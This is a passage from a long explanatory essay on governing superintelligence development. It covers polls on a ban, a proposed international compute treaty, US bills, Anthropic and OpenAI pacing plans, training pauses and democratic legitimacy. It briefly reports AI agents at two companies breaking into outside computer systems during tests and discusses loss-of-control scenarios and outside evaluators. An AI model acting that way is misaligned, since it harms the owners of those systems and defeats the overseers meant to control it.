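Even a perfectly open share sale benefits people who invested earlier. One reader of Bostrom's paper had refused an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to the risk of extinction. The reader objected that the plan would give enormous returns to people who had accepted such invitations. LessWrong, the forum that republished the paper, credits this objection to Wei Dai. By the time of the listing, Anthropic was worth about 1,500 times that $1 billion, although issuing new shares had reduced early investors' stakes.

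Bostrom replied that these people had followed the rules of the existing system, and that society should hesitate to punish them afterwards. Governments could still tax their gains, as long as the rates did not approach 100%. This is a fair answer to calls to confiscate the shares, but the outcome depends on the tax's rate and threshold. Bostrom's casual example was an extra 10% on gains above a trillion dollars. Each of Anthropic's founders had about $20 billion, so none of them would have paid it.

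## A ban until scientists and the public agree

Bostrom and Forethought ask who should own an AGI project. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would rather that nobody built a superintelligence yet. The institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published the Statement in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both:

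1. broad agreement among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and
2. "strong public buy-in".

The announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists supporters who agree on little else. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates. By late July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō.

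One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition well, but the second goes further, because the public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe.

### What the pollsters asked

FLI released a poll with the Statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the results from 2,000 American adults, who answered online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It added that such systems might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that proponents expected enormous benefits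 and that critics warned of extreme risks. Their views on how to develop it were:

| View of superhuman AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
| Views that the pollster classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |

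The first two rows make up the 64% in Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Hardin's announcement describes everyone in that 64% as wanting scientific agreement first, but nearly half of them wanted no superhuman AI at all. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which discloses that FLI funds its publisher, reports the two groups separately.

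FLI also describes the 5% as supporters of fast, unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes people who would leave the matter to ordinary business and people with ambiguous views. The poll is good evidence that few Americans want development at maximum speed, but it doesn't show that 95% want a ban.

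Polls from 2026 show similar unease, though the results depend heavily on the choices offered. In September, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. Someone who wanted only the pause might well have supported the whole bill.

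That month, the firm Public First ran a poll for Politico that asked respondents to choose between two views: that AI was already good enough and work on stronger models should pause, or that the work should continue because of its benefits. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% of Americans chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. A Ukrainian summary, irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, reports that support for a pause ranged from 45% to 51% across Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States, and opposition from 31% to 40%.

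Milder proposals are more popular. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely American voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) put the share who think AI is moving too fast at 64%. But the main finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* was that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligence. Most Americans favor caution, and a majority probably opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, but support for stopping all advanced AI work is weaker.

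### Whether to build it at all

These polls ask people about a decision that companies are already making. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, object to that arrangement. Seth Lazar is a philosopher and Alex Pascal a former White House adviser. Their argument is about AGI, so it covers more than the Statement does:

1. AGI would profoundly change everyone's economy, politics and culture.
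2. In a democracy, people govern together as equals, at least through their representatives.
3. AGI is not inevitable. Societies have held back other technologies, such as human cloning, so building it is a choice.
4. A few people at very few companies are making that choice.
5. Companies may invite the public's "inputs", but they still control the agenda and decide where inputs are welcome.
6. So the public must first decide whether it wants AGI at all. Lazar and Pascal call this a "democratic greenlight", as opposed to mere guardrails.

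The fifth step is the most useful. A developer who lets residents choose the colour of a new tower has not asked them whether they want one. Lazar and Pascal add that investors who have put tens of billions of dollars into a company will set its agenda whatever its corporate structure, and cite the OpenAI board's short-lived dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023.

Step 3 is weaker. Nobody expected to lose a war or a market by not cloning people, but many governments and companies fear losing both if a rival gets AGI first. A country that refused to build AGI could still be affected by AGI built elsewhere.

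The argument also needs a reason to treat AGI differently from smartphones, which changed daily life without a vote. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) suggest that the moral case for making a decision democratically is stronger when it harms or benefits outsiders, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the trouble of consulting them. A superintelligence would meet all three tests if it were anything like what its developers expect.

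If the public chose AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want a well-funded public project alongside the private ones. But they fear that even a safe AGI would end democracy. If it governed better than people, a town might first let it run the buses, then set the transport budget, and finally decide what the town should care about. People would have given up power willingly, because the AI did the work well. Lazar and Pascal also read decades of research on automation as showing that people who are supposed to step in at critical moments usually fail to.

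This is a problem for the Statement's first condition. Scientists might agree that a system is controllable, but they can't certify that the people operating it will use that control.

### How a prohibition would work

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe what a prohibition like the Statement's might involve. They argue that the United States would gain only about six months by stopping alone, because a Chinese company would catch up. They therefore propose a coalition led by both countries, which would pressure all other countries to join.

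The agreement would limit the total number of calculations developers may use to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a thousandth of the one in Forethought's plan. Training some existing models took more computation than this limit would allow. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, and there would be exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

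Inspectors can enforce such limits because training needs thousands of expensive chips. Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Inside, inspectors would check that the chips were running permitted models and not training forbidden ones.

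The coalition would also make some research illegal. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If an H100 does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, sixteen of them would need about two years to do 10²⁴ calculations. After a little over four years of algorithmic improvement at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about a week. The coalition would have to stop the research or keep lowering the limits until it was inspecting home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it worked. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, informants and intelligence.

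Members would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project.

The halt might last for decades. The conditions for lifting it could include a years-long record of success in alignment research (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. An executive council would govern the agreement. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, so those two governments could end the ban without asking anyone else. Scher and colleagues quote both of the Statement's conditions, but their outline includes a counterpart only to the first among the conditions for lifting the ban.

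Scientific consensus may also be hard to reach under the ban. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system, which the agreement would forbid. Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that studying such a system is the dangerous part. If both are right, scientists might take a very long time to agree.

### Bills and treaties

Politicians have begun to propose bans. In March 2026, a draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the Statement's two conditions in support of a moratorium on new data centres. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department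 had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. The pause would apply to systems that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train.

The sponsors had trouble defining what they wanted to ban. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would cover AGI and perhaps some existing models. The 23 September press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrowed the wording to "exceeds" and "most domains". Even that is much broader than the superhuman AI in FLI's poll, so the poll's 64% can't simply count as support for the bill.

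The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The next day, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's backers, urged her party to make a pause its priority on the first day of the new Congress. The bills were still in committee later that month, and President Trump, who has resisted sweeping regulation, could veto them. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that only Congress could undo the ban once it was law. But Congress could do so at any time, with or without scientific consensus, so the "permanent" ban could in practice be easier to lift than the Statement's conditional one.

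In Britain, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a similar bill by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

Treaties are even slower. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that after a week of negotiations in Geneva in November, governments agreed to spend two more years discussing weapons that choose their own targets. Activists said most countries supported work towards a treaty, and accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The same could happen with a ban on superintelligence, because it would most need the agreement of the countries best able to build the technology.

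### What could count as strong public buy-in

The Statement doesn't define buy-in. Ovadya and colleagues have devised a scale, the Democracy Levels, which measures how much power an authority has passed to a democratic process. Here the authority is whoever could otherwise lift the ban alone:

| Level | The public's power | Example: lifting the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The American and Chinese governments decide |
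| 1 | Informs the decision | They commission a poll and interpret it as they like |
| 2 | Writes a decision that stands unless the authority vetoes or amends it under set rules | A citizens' assembly drafts the terms for lifting the ban |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The governments hold a referendum and must obey the result |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically | A scientific consensus triggers the referendum |
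| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such votes | Voters and elected bodies control the procedure itself |

Most of what companies have done so far is at level 1. Anthropic, for example, asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose principles for an AI system, and used one of the resulting clauses in training a model it released. Lazar and Pascal would call this an input. Ovadya and colleagues count it as informing a decision, because Anthropic had not committed in advance to any rule for accepting the results.

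An opinion poll is normally at level 1 too. It could have more force if a treaty forbade lifting the ban until polls showed, say, two-thirds support. But people answer polls quickly, and their answers may change. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 72% of those who scored highest on a test of knowledge about what AI can do opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. Yet people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were among the most likely to support unrestricted development, so it is hard to predict how a better-informed public would answer.

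A citizens' assembly deals with this by giving randomly chosen people time to hear experts and debate. Its weakness is that everyone else takes no part and may not even know about it. Ovadya and colleagues therefore judge such processes by whether the wider public knows about and accepts them, as well as by how well they represent people and resist manipulation. They warn that giving binding power to a badly designed process could be worse than giving it none.

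A vote has the clearest authority if it is on the right question. The midterms were about many things besides AI. Landes reports that American communities also voted on about 45 measures concerning data centres and passed about 33 that restricted them. But those voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so their votes are not evidence that they oppose superintelligence.

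Ratification gives elected representatives a say when a ban begins, and in the United States two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. But the Statement requires public buy-in before the ban ends. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, yet President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it in 2002 without a Senate vote. To meet the second condition, a treaty would need a clause requiring a vote before anyone lifted the ban.

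The threshold matters as much as the method. If scientists agreed that superhuman AI would be safe, the 34% who were waiting for confirmation in the 2025 poll might join the 16% who were already willing, making 50%. If everyone with ambiguous views also agreed, the total would be 66%. The poll that FLI cites against superintelligence is thus compatible with a later majority for it, though people waiting for proof might still say no once they have it. The Statement doesn't specify whether 50% or 66% would be "strong".

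### Whose public?

FLI polled only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. The six countries Public First polled are all fairly rich. If the American public alone could lift the ban, the plan would exclude as many people as the national AGI project that Bostrom criticised. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, one of the two governments in charge would be China's, which doesn't hold competitive national elections.

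Ovadya and colleagues favour assemblies chosen by lot partly because they can work for a population of any size, including the whole world. In a global assembly of 1,000, about 42 members would be American. Such an assembly would more fairly represent the people who bear the risk, but it is hard to imagine either the American or the Chinese government obeying it.

Even if three-quarters of the world approved of building a superintelligence, two billion people would not. Overriding a minority is a more serious problem for Bostrom's launch, which might kill everyone. It is less serious under the Statement, whose first condition is that scientists agree a superintelligence would be safe. If the scientists were right, the minority would be losing an argument about what kind of world to live in, as people do in every election. Public agreement would be much harder to defend as a reason to go ahead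 if scientists did not also agree.

### Is the danger real?

In the online magazine Persuasion, a writer who has worked with computers since almost the beginning of the industry argues that supporters of a ban have misdescribed AI. The writer calls intelligence a subjective judgement, more like beauty than a measurable quantity. Computers have helped to write programs since languages such as Fortran appeared, so the writer sees AI that programs itself as only the next step, and argues that it will eventually stop improving, as other processes do. The writer dismisses as preposterous the idea that machines will form their own goals and decide to exterminate people.

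The point about intelligence is a serious difficulty for the American bill, since a court would have to decide whether a system exceeded "human cognitive performance". Scher and colleagues avoid this difficulty by limiting computation, although that also rules out harmless models. The point about Fortran is less convincing. Fortran translated instructions that a programmer had written, whereas Anthropic says its model now completes most of some research tasks from a brief instruction. Improvement may well level off, but the argument does not show that it will do so below the level at which people lose control.

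Scher and colleagues reply that an AI's behaviour comes from training, not from goals that engineers write into it, and that nobody can be certain how it will act in new situations. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. This implies that most of those researchers put it lower. Scientists have no consensus on whether superintelligence would be catastrophic or safe. The underlying disagreement between the Statement's supporters and the Persuasion author is over the burden of proof, which the supporters think lies with the builders.

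### The cost in lost inventions

The Persuasion article also asks whether people should give up a universal vaccine because someone might use the same AI to design a virus. Its author prefers to regulate AI as governments have regulated railways and aircraft, dealing with harms as they appear. This approach relies on people surviving the first accident and learning from it, so it would not work for an accident that killed everyone. The choice between this approach and a ban therefore depends again on how likely such an accident is.

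Most people don't seem hostile to useful inventions. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 58% considered the possibility of ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI. A ban they supported might still block a cure by accident, if the cure needed a general system larger than the treaty allowed. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up some benefits. Bostrom would count the people who died waiting, and the benefits of a ban lasting decades would have to outweigh those deaths.

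### The price of enforcement

A ban on this scale would need inspectors in data centres, a register of chips and government monitoring of what thousands of researchers were working on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers. They propose narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries, and argue that the present course is more dangerous because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a superintelligence soon, but people who think superintelligence is a fantasy would be accepting surveillance as protection against a threat they don't believe in.

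If the research restrictions hold, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres and leave ordinary computers alone. If researchers keep finding better algorithms in secret, smaller and smaller machines will become dangerous, and governments will have to choose between watching many more people and letting the ban fail.

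## The attempts of 2026 to slow development

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to halt the most advanced work together. The attempts of 2026 were smaller. Two leading companies stopped or delayed some of their own work and asked for rules that would slow their rivals too, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk.

### A weaker pledge and the pauses of the summer

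In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old promise had bound only Anthropic, which was free to change it. The new policy makes sense for a company in a race where slowing down alone brings the worst result. However, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that pauses only when it is well ahead may therefore never pause.

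A public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July. It could persuade people but was not binding. Amodei used the letter's title for his own plan two months later.

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work in August after AI agents at both companies broke into outside computer systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said this pause came at a "real competitive cost" and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

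Each company decided for itself when to pause and when to resume. The pauses show that a company can stop when something has gone badly wrong. Amodei next proposed slowing down even when nothing had gone wrong, which is harder.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The summer's incidents had also convinced him that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not want to halt training.

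His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
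3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the problem of verifying them.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when people first proposed one. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or attack anything, so trying to make them safe was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger. Like Bostrom's plan to build AGI quickly and then pause, this approach depends on researchers keeping control of the models they study, but the summer's break-ins happened during tests.

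Without evaluators, nobody outside a company would know whether it had slowed down. Amodei's main example is METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. He compares its role to that of supervisors who work inside banks. In a television interview reported in Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026), he compared the role to a food inspector's. The interviewer objected that no inspector could keep up with this technology. Amodei answered that evaluators could say how fast they were able to follow it, and that this could help set the speed limit.

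That answer ties the pace to what people can check, which seems more sensible than picking a date. But METR's staff are in the building at the company's invitation, whereas a food inspector works for the government and can have a kitchen closed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property. An evaluator who sees only some of the work can confirm that one training run is late but may not know about another.

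### Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg

Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. He also promised to admit evaluators on the same terms.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also expressed support. However, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding them would make it harder for criminals to misuse a model, but it would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use a model to build the next one without releasing it.

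Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to a model Meta had chosen to hold back, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In the summer's incidents, however, agents broke into other people's computers, which is evidence against the idea that an unsafe system mainly hurts the company that built it. If it did, each company would have enough reason to be careful, and Zuckerberg would be right.

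### Washington and Beijing

Amodei's second and third steps need governments, and President Trump did not want to slow down. Alberto's September commentary, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month, according to the Associated Press, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

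On 29 September, however, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. These measures concern how carefully companies check their work, so Trump could sign the accord without agreeing to any limit on speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei counts the accord as support for measures like his embedded evaluators.

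A few days before the signing, Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. After the meeting, the American government announced a channel through which the two countries would report AI incidents to each other, and a continuing dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. Amodei applauded the channel. It may well be a necessary beginning, since governments that have never told each other about an accident are unlikely to admit each other's inspectors. But it does not commit either country to slowing AI development.

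Part of Amodei's plan makes an agreement with China harder. According to The Indian Express, he wants to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China and to protect American models from theft. He reasons that American companies can safely slow down only if China cannot overtake them. A longer lead does reduce what a company loses by waiting, but the restrictions also give China a reason to suspect that the slowdown is meant to preserve that lead. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and shut it out of governing the technology.

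The suspicion is understandable and would remain even if everyone in Washington were sincere. Forethought's plan at least offers countries outside the project cheap access to models and a share of the profits if they accept a limit. In his third step, Amodei asks for cooperation without saying what China would receive in return.

### Six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident caused the delay. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and would wait longer if necessary.

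The company used the time to work on safety and security. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved to this work from improving the models' abilities, that more than a hundred others would follow, and that the company had dealt with over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the delay.

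Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. A company that leads by three months could lose nearly half its lead in a six-week delay. But six weeks is a short time for safety research. In September he had hoped for an extra year or two. In one example from Bostrom's model, the best pause was 1.3 years, more than eleven times as long as six weeks.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, argues that Anthropic's claims are hard to check, because nobody outside the company saw the original date and the company alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models ten days before it listed on the stock exchange.

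The article also contains some evidence in Anthropic's favour. The company had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and listed this among the risks to its business. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the writer believes that Anthropic did postpone something. Securities law gave outsiders a partial check that the company's safety promises had not, but they still could not tell whether Anthropic would have been ready in November anyway.

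### What a waiting period could do

Anthropic also adopted a rule to slow the loop that Good described. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. It may use the model for safety and security research immediately. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

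Two weeks makes little difference while a new model takes months to build. If AI systems did nearly all the work, however, the wait would matter much more, because it would limit the number of generations in a year no matter how fast the machines were. Take the example from Chalmers's argument in which each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, so that 49 generations bring a hundredfold increase. Suppose, too, that designing and training each new model takes no time at all:

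| Wait after each generation | Most generations in a year | Shortest time for 49 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | None |
| 14 days | 26 | About 2 years |
| 60 days | 6 | About 8 years |
| 90 days | 4 | About 12 years |

A 90-day wait would therefore stretch an overnight intelligence explosion over a decade, giving people time to watch it and perhaps stop it. This is a better argument for the rule than anything it can achieve now.

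The figures are based on small improvements, though. A wait limits how often models improve but not by how much. If each generation were twice as intelligent as the last, seven would be enough, and with 90-day waits they would take less than two years. Companies might also divide one large improvement into many small ones. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes the proposed legal wait as applying to a much more capable model, and each small improvement might fall below that threshold. To prevent this, a law would have to add up all the gains since the last wait.

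The exemption for safety research is another way around the rule. Exempting this research makes sense because it is the main reason for waiting, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. For now, Anthropic decides which of its own research counts as safety research.

### Amodei wants a law, Altman an agreement

Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough. His November essay outlines a federal law that would require companies to assess a model's risks before training it and again before releasing it. Companies would also have to let public agencies or licensed outsiders test the model. According to Diario TI, these testers could block its training or release. The law would also require embedded evaluators, waiting periods and a controlled pace. Amodei wants states to be free to impose stricter rules in most areas.

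A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own plan. They want limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, because even one that shared our values might become too hard for people to understand or control. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. At the first limit, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what a model was doing.

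OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. A perfect predictor would score 1. A company can calculate perplexity for any language model, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

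Altman says society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. His plan gives governments no particular role in that decision and includes no inspector or penalty. If one company broke the agreement, the others could complain or break it too. Amodei's plan is better in this respect, since a law can bind companies that disagree with it.

Amodei has asked for a regulator that could block Anthropic's own models, which is some evidence that his company races only because its rivals do. He is less clear about stopping altogether, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. A treaty that China obeyed would answer Amodei's objection if his main concern is that China would carry on. But if he would still object because of the benefits people would lose, he disagrees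 with supporters of a ban about whether to stop, and better inspectors would not resolve that.

### Whether anyone can hold a chosen pace

Keeping AI development at a chosen pace requires a way to measure that pace and a willingness to slow down. The companies have shown that they can slow down, for two weeks in one case and at least six in another, but nobody can yet measure the pace of the whole industry. Anthropic grades the share of research that its own models lead, OpenAI calculates its own perplexity, and no outside body can combine the two measures. It is therefore impossible to say whether the industry as a whole moved more slowly in the autumn than it otherwise would have.

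No one with power over all the companies has tried to slow development either. The American government could do so by law, at least at home, but by the end of November it had chosen a voluntary accord and a channel to Beijing. Because that was a political choice, it is weak evidence about what a government could do if it wanted to. The evidence about companies is more discouraging. Anthropic abandoned its strictest promise before the events that might have tested it, and its later pauses lasted only as long as it thought they should.

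### "Who elected you?"

Amodei has been unusually willing to question his own right to make these decisions. In a *60 Minutes* interview, Anderson Cooper told him that nobody had voted for such a large change to society. *I'm deeply uncomfortable* (Rogelberg, 2026) dates the interview to November 2025. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that he replied that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions" being in the hands of a few companies and a few people. When Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, he said that no one had.

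Amodei went further in a second interview that September, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He said it had always been strange for a private company to build this technology. Asked whether he would give it up to the government, he said he might give it to "the right combination of governments", since a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. When the interviewer asked whether he meant handing over Anthropic, he limited his proposal to joint oversight, which he thought would take years to arrange.

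Amodei admits that he has no mandate, so he has to defend his company by its results. His defence is that other people would build AI anyway, and that Anthropic may make them build it more carefully. He argues that when Anthropic adopts a good safety practice, recruits and customers begin to expect the same from its competitors. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic may make its rivals both safer and faster, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

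A critic in the newsletter Obsolete says that this misses the question of whether to build AI. In November Amodei wrote that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. The critic replies that such a process would begin with that question, much as Lazar and Pascal had argued in 2023. In his September essay, Amodei asks only that society "have a say in how this technology is used". The critic calls Anthropic's consultation of Americans on its model's principles dressed-up "market research", because the company alone decided what to do with the answers.

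The critic also argues that, on Amodei's own forecast, the public would get its say after the decision had been made. Amodei thinks that joint governance would take years, but that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027.

Amodei answers that many companies and countries can now build powerful AI, so how they do it matters as much as whether they should. This argument has some force for a single company, since the work would continue elsewhere if Anthropic closed. It has less force for governments acting together, because they could at least attempt to stop the work, and the public is entitled to ask them to try.

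### Should people vote on inventions?

A columnist in Townhall (2026), a conservative American outlet, thinks that Cooper asked the wrong question. The columnist argues that nobody elected Amodei or Altman and nobody should have, because voters are bad at foreseeing what an invention will become and would reject most inventions out of fear. The columnist adds that companies already answer to customers, who reward useful products, and to a government that regulates their effects. In the columnist's view, voting lets people consent to power and remove those who hold it, but doesn't make them competent to plan the future.

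The columnist is right to separate legitimacy from competence. A referendum on electric lighting in 1880 would have taught people little about the technology. But hardly anyone proposes voting on every new product, which would leave a country making very few. The argument is about one technology that its own builders say might escape human control, and the public can vote on that technology without voting on others.

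Markets are also a poor check on this danger. Customers can influence a company by no longer paying for its chatbot, but a disaster could also kill people who never bought one and so have no such influence. Customers may even reward the risk if a less careful company is first to offer a better product.

Representative government is a more promising check, and the two sides disagree about it less than they seem to. Lazar and Pascal accept that people can govern through representatives. Congress could hold hearings and vote on whether to allow a superintelligence at all, without every citizen having to understand how one works. The Townhall columnist would instead have Congress regulate the effects of what companies build, but by the time some effects appear, it might be too late to regulate them.

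The columnist concludes that democracy belongs in deciding "who holds power and how far that power reaches". Unlike a new kind of telephone, a machine that could overrule the people who built it raises that question, so the columnist's own rule also implies that voters or their representatives should decide whether anyone may build it.

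## Handing decisions over to a superintelligence

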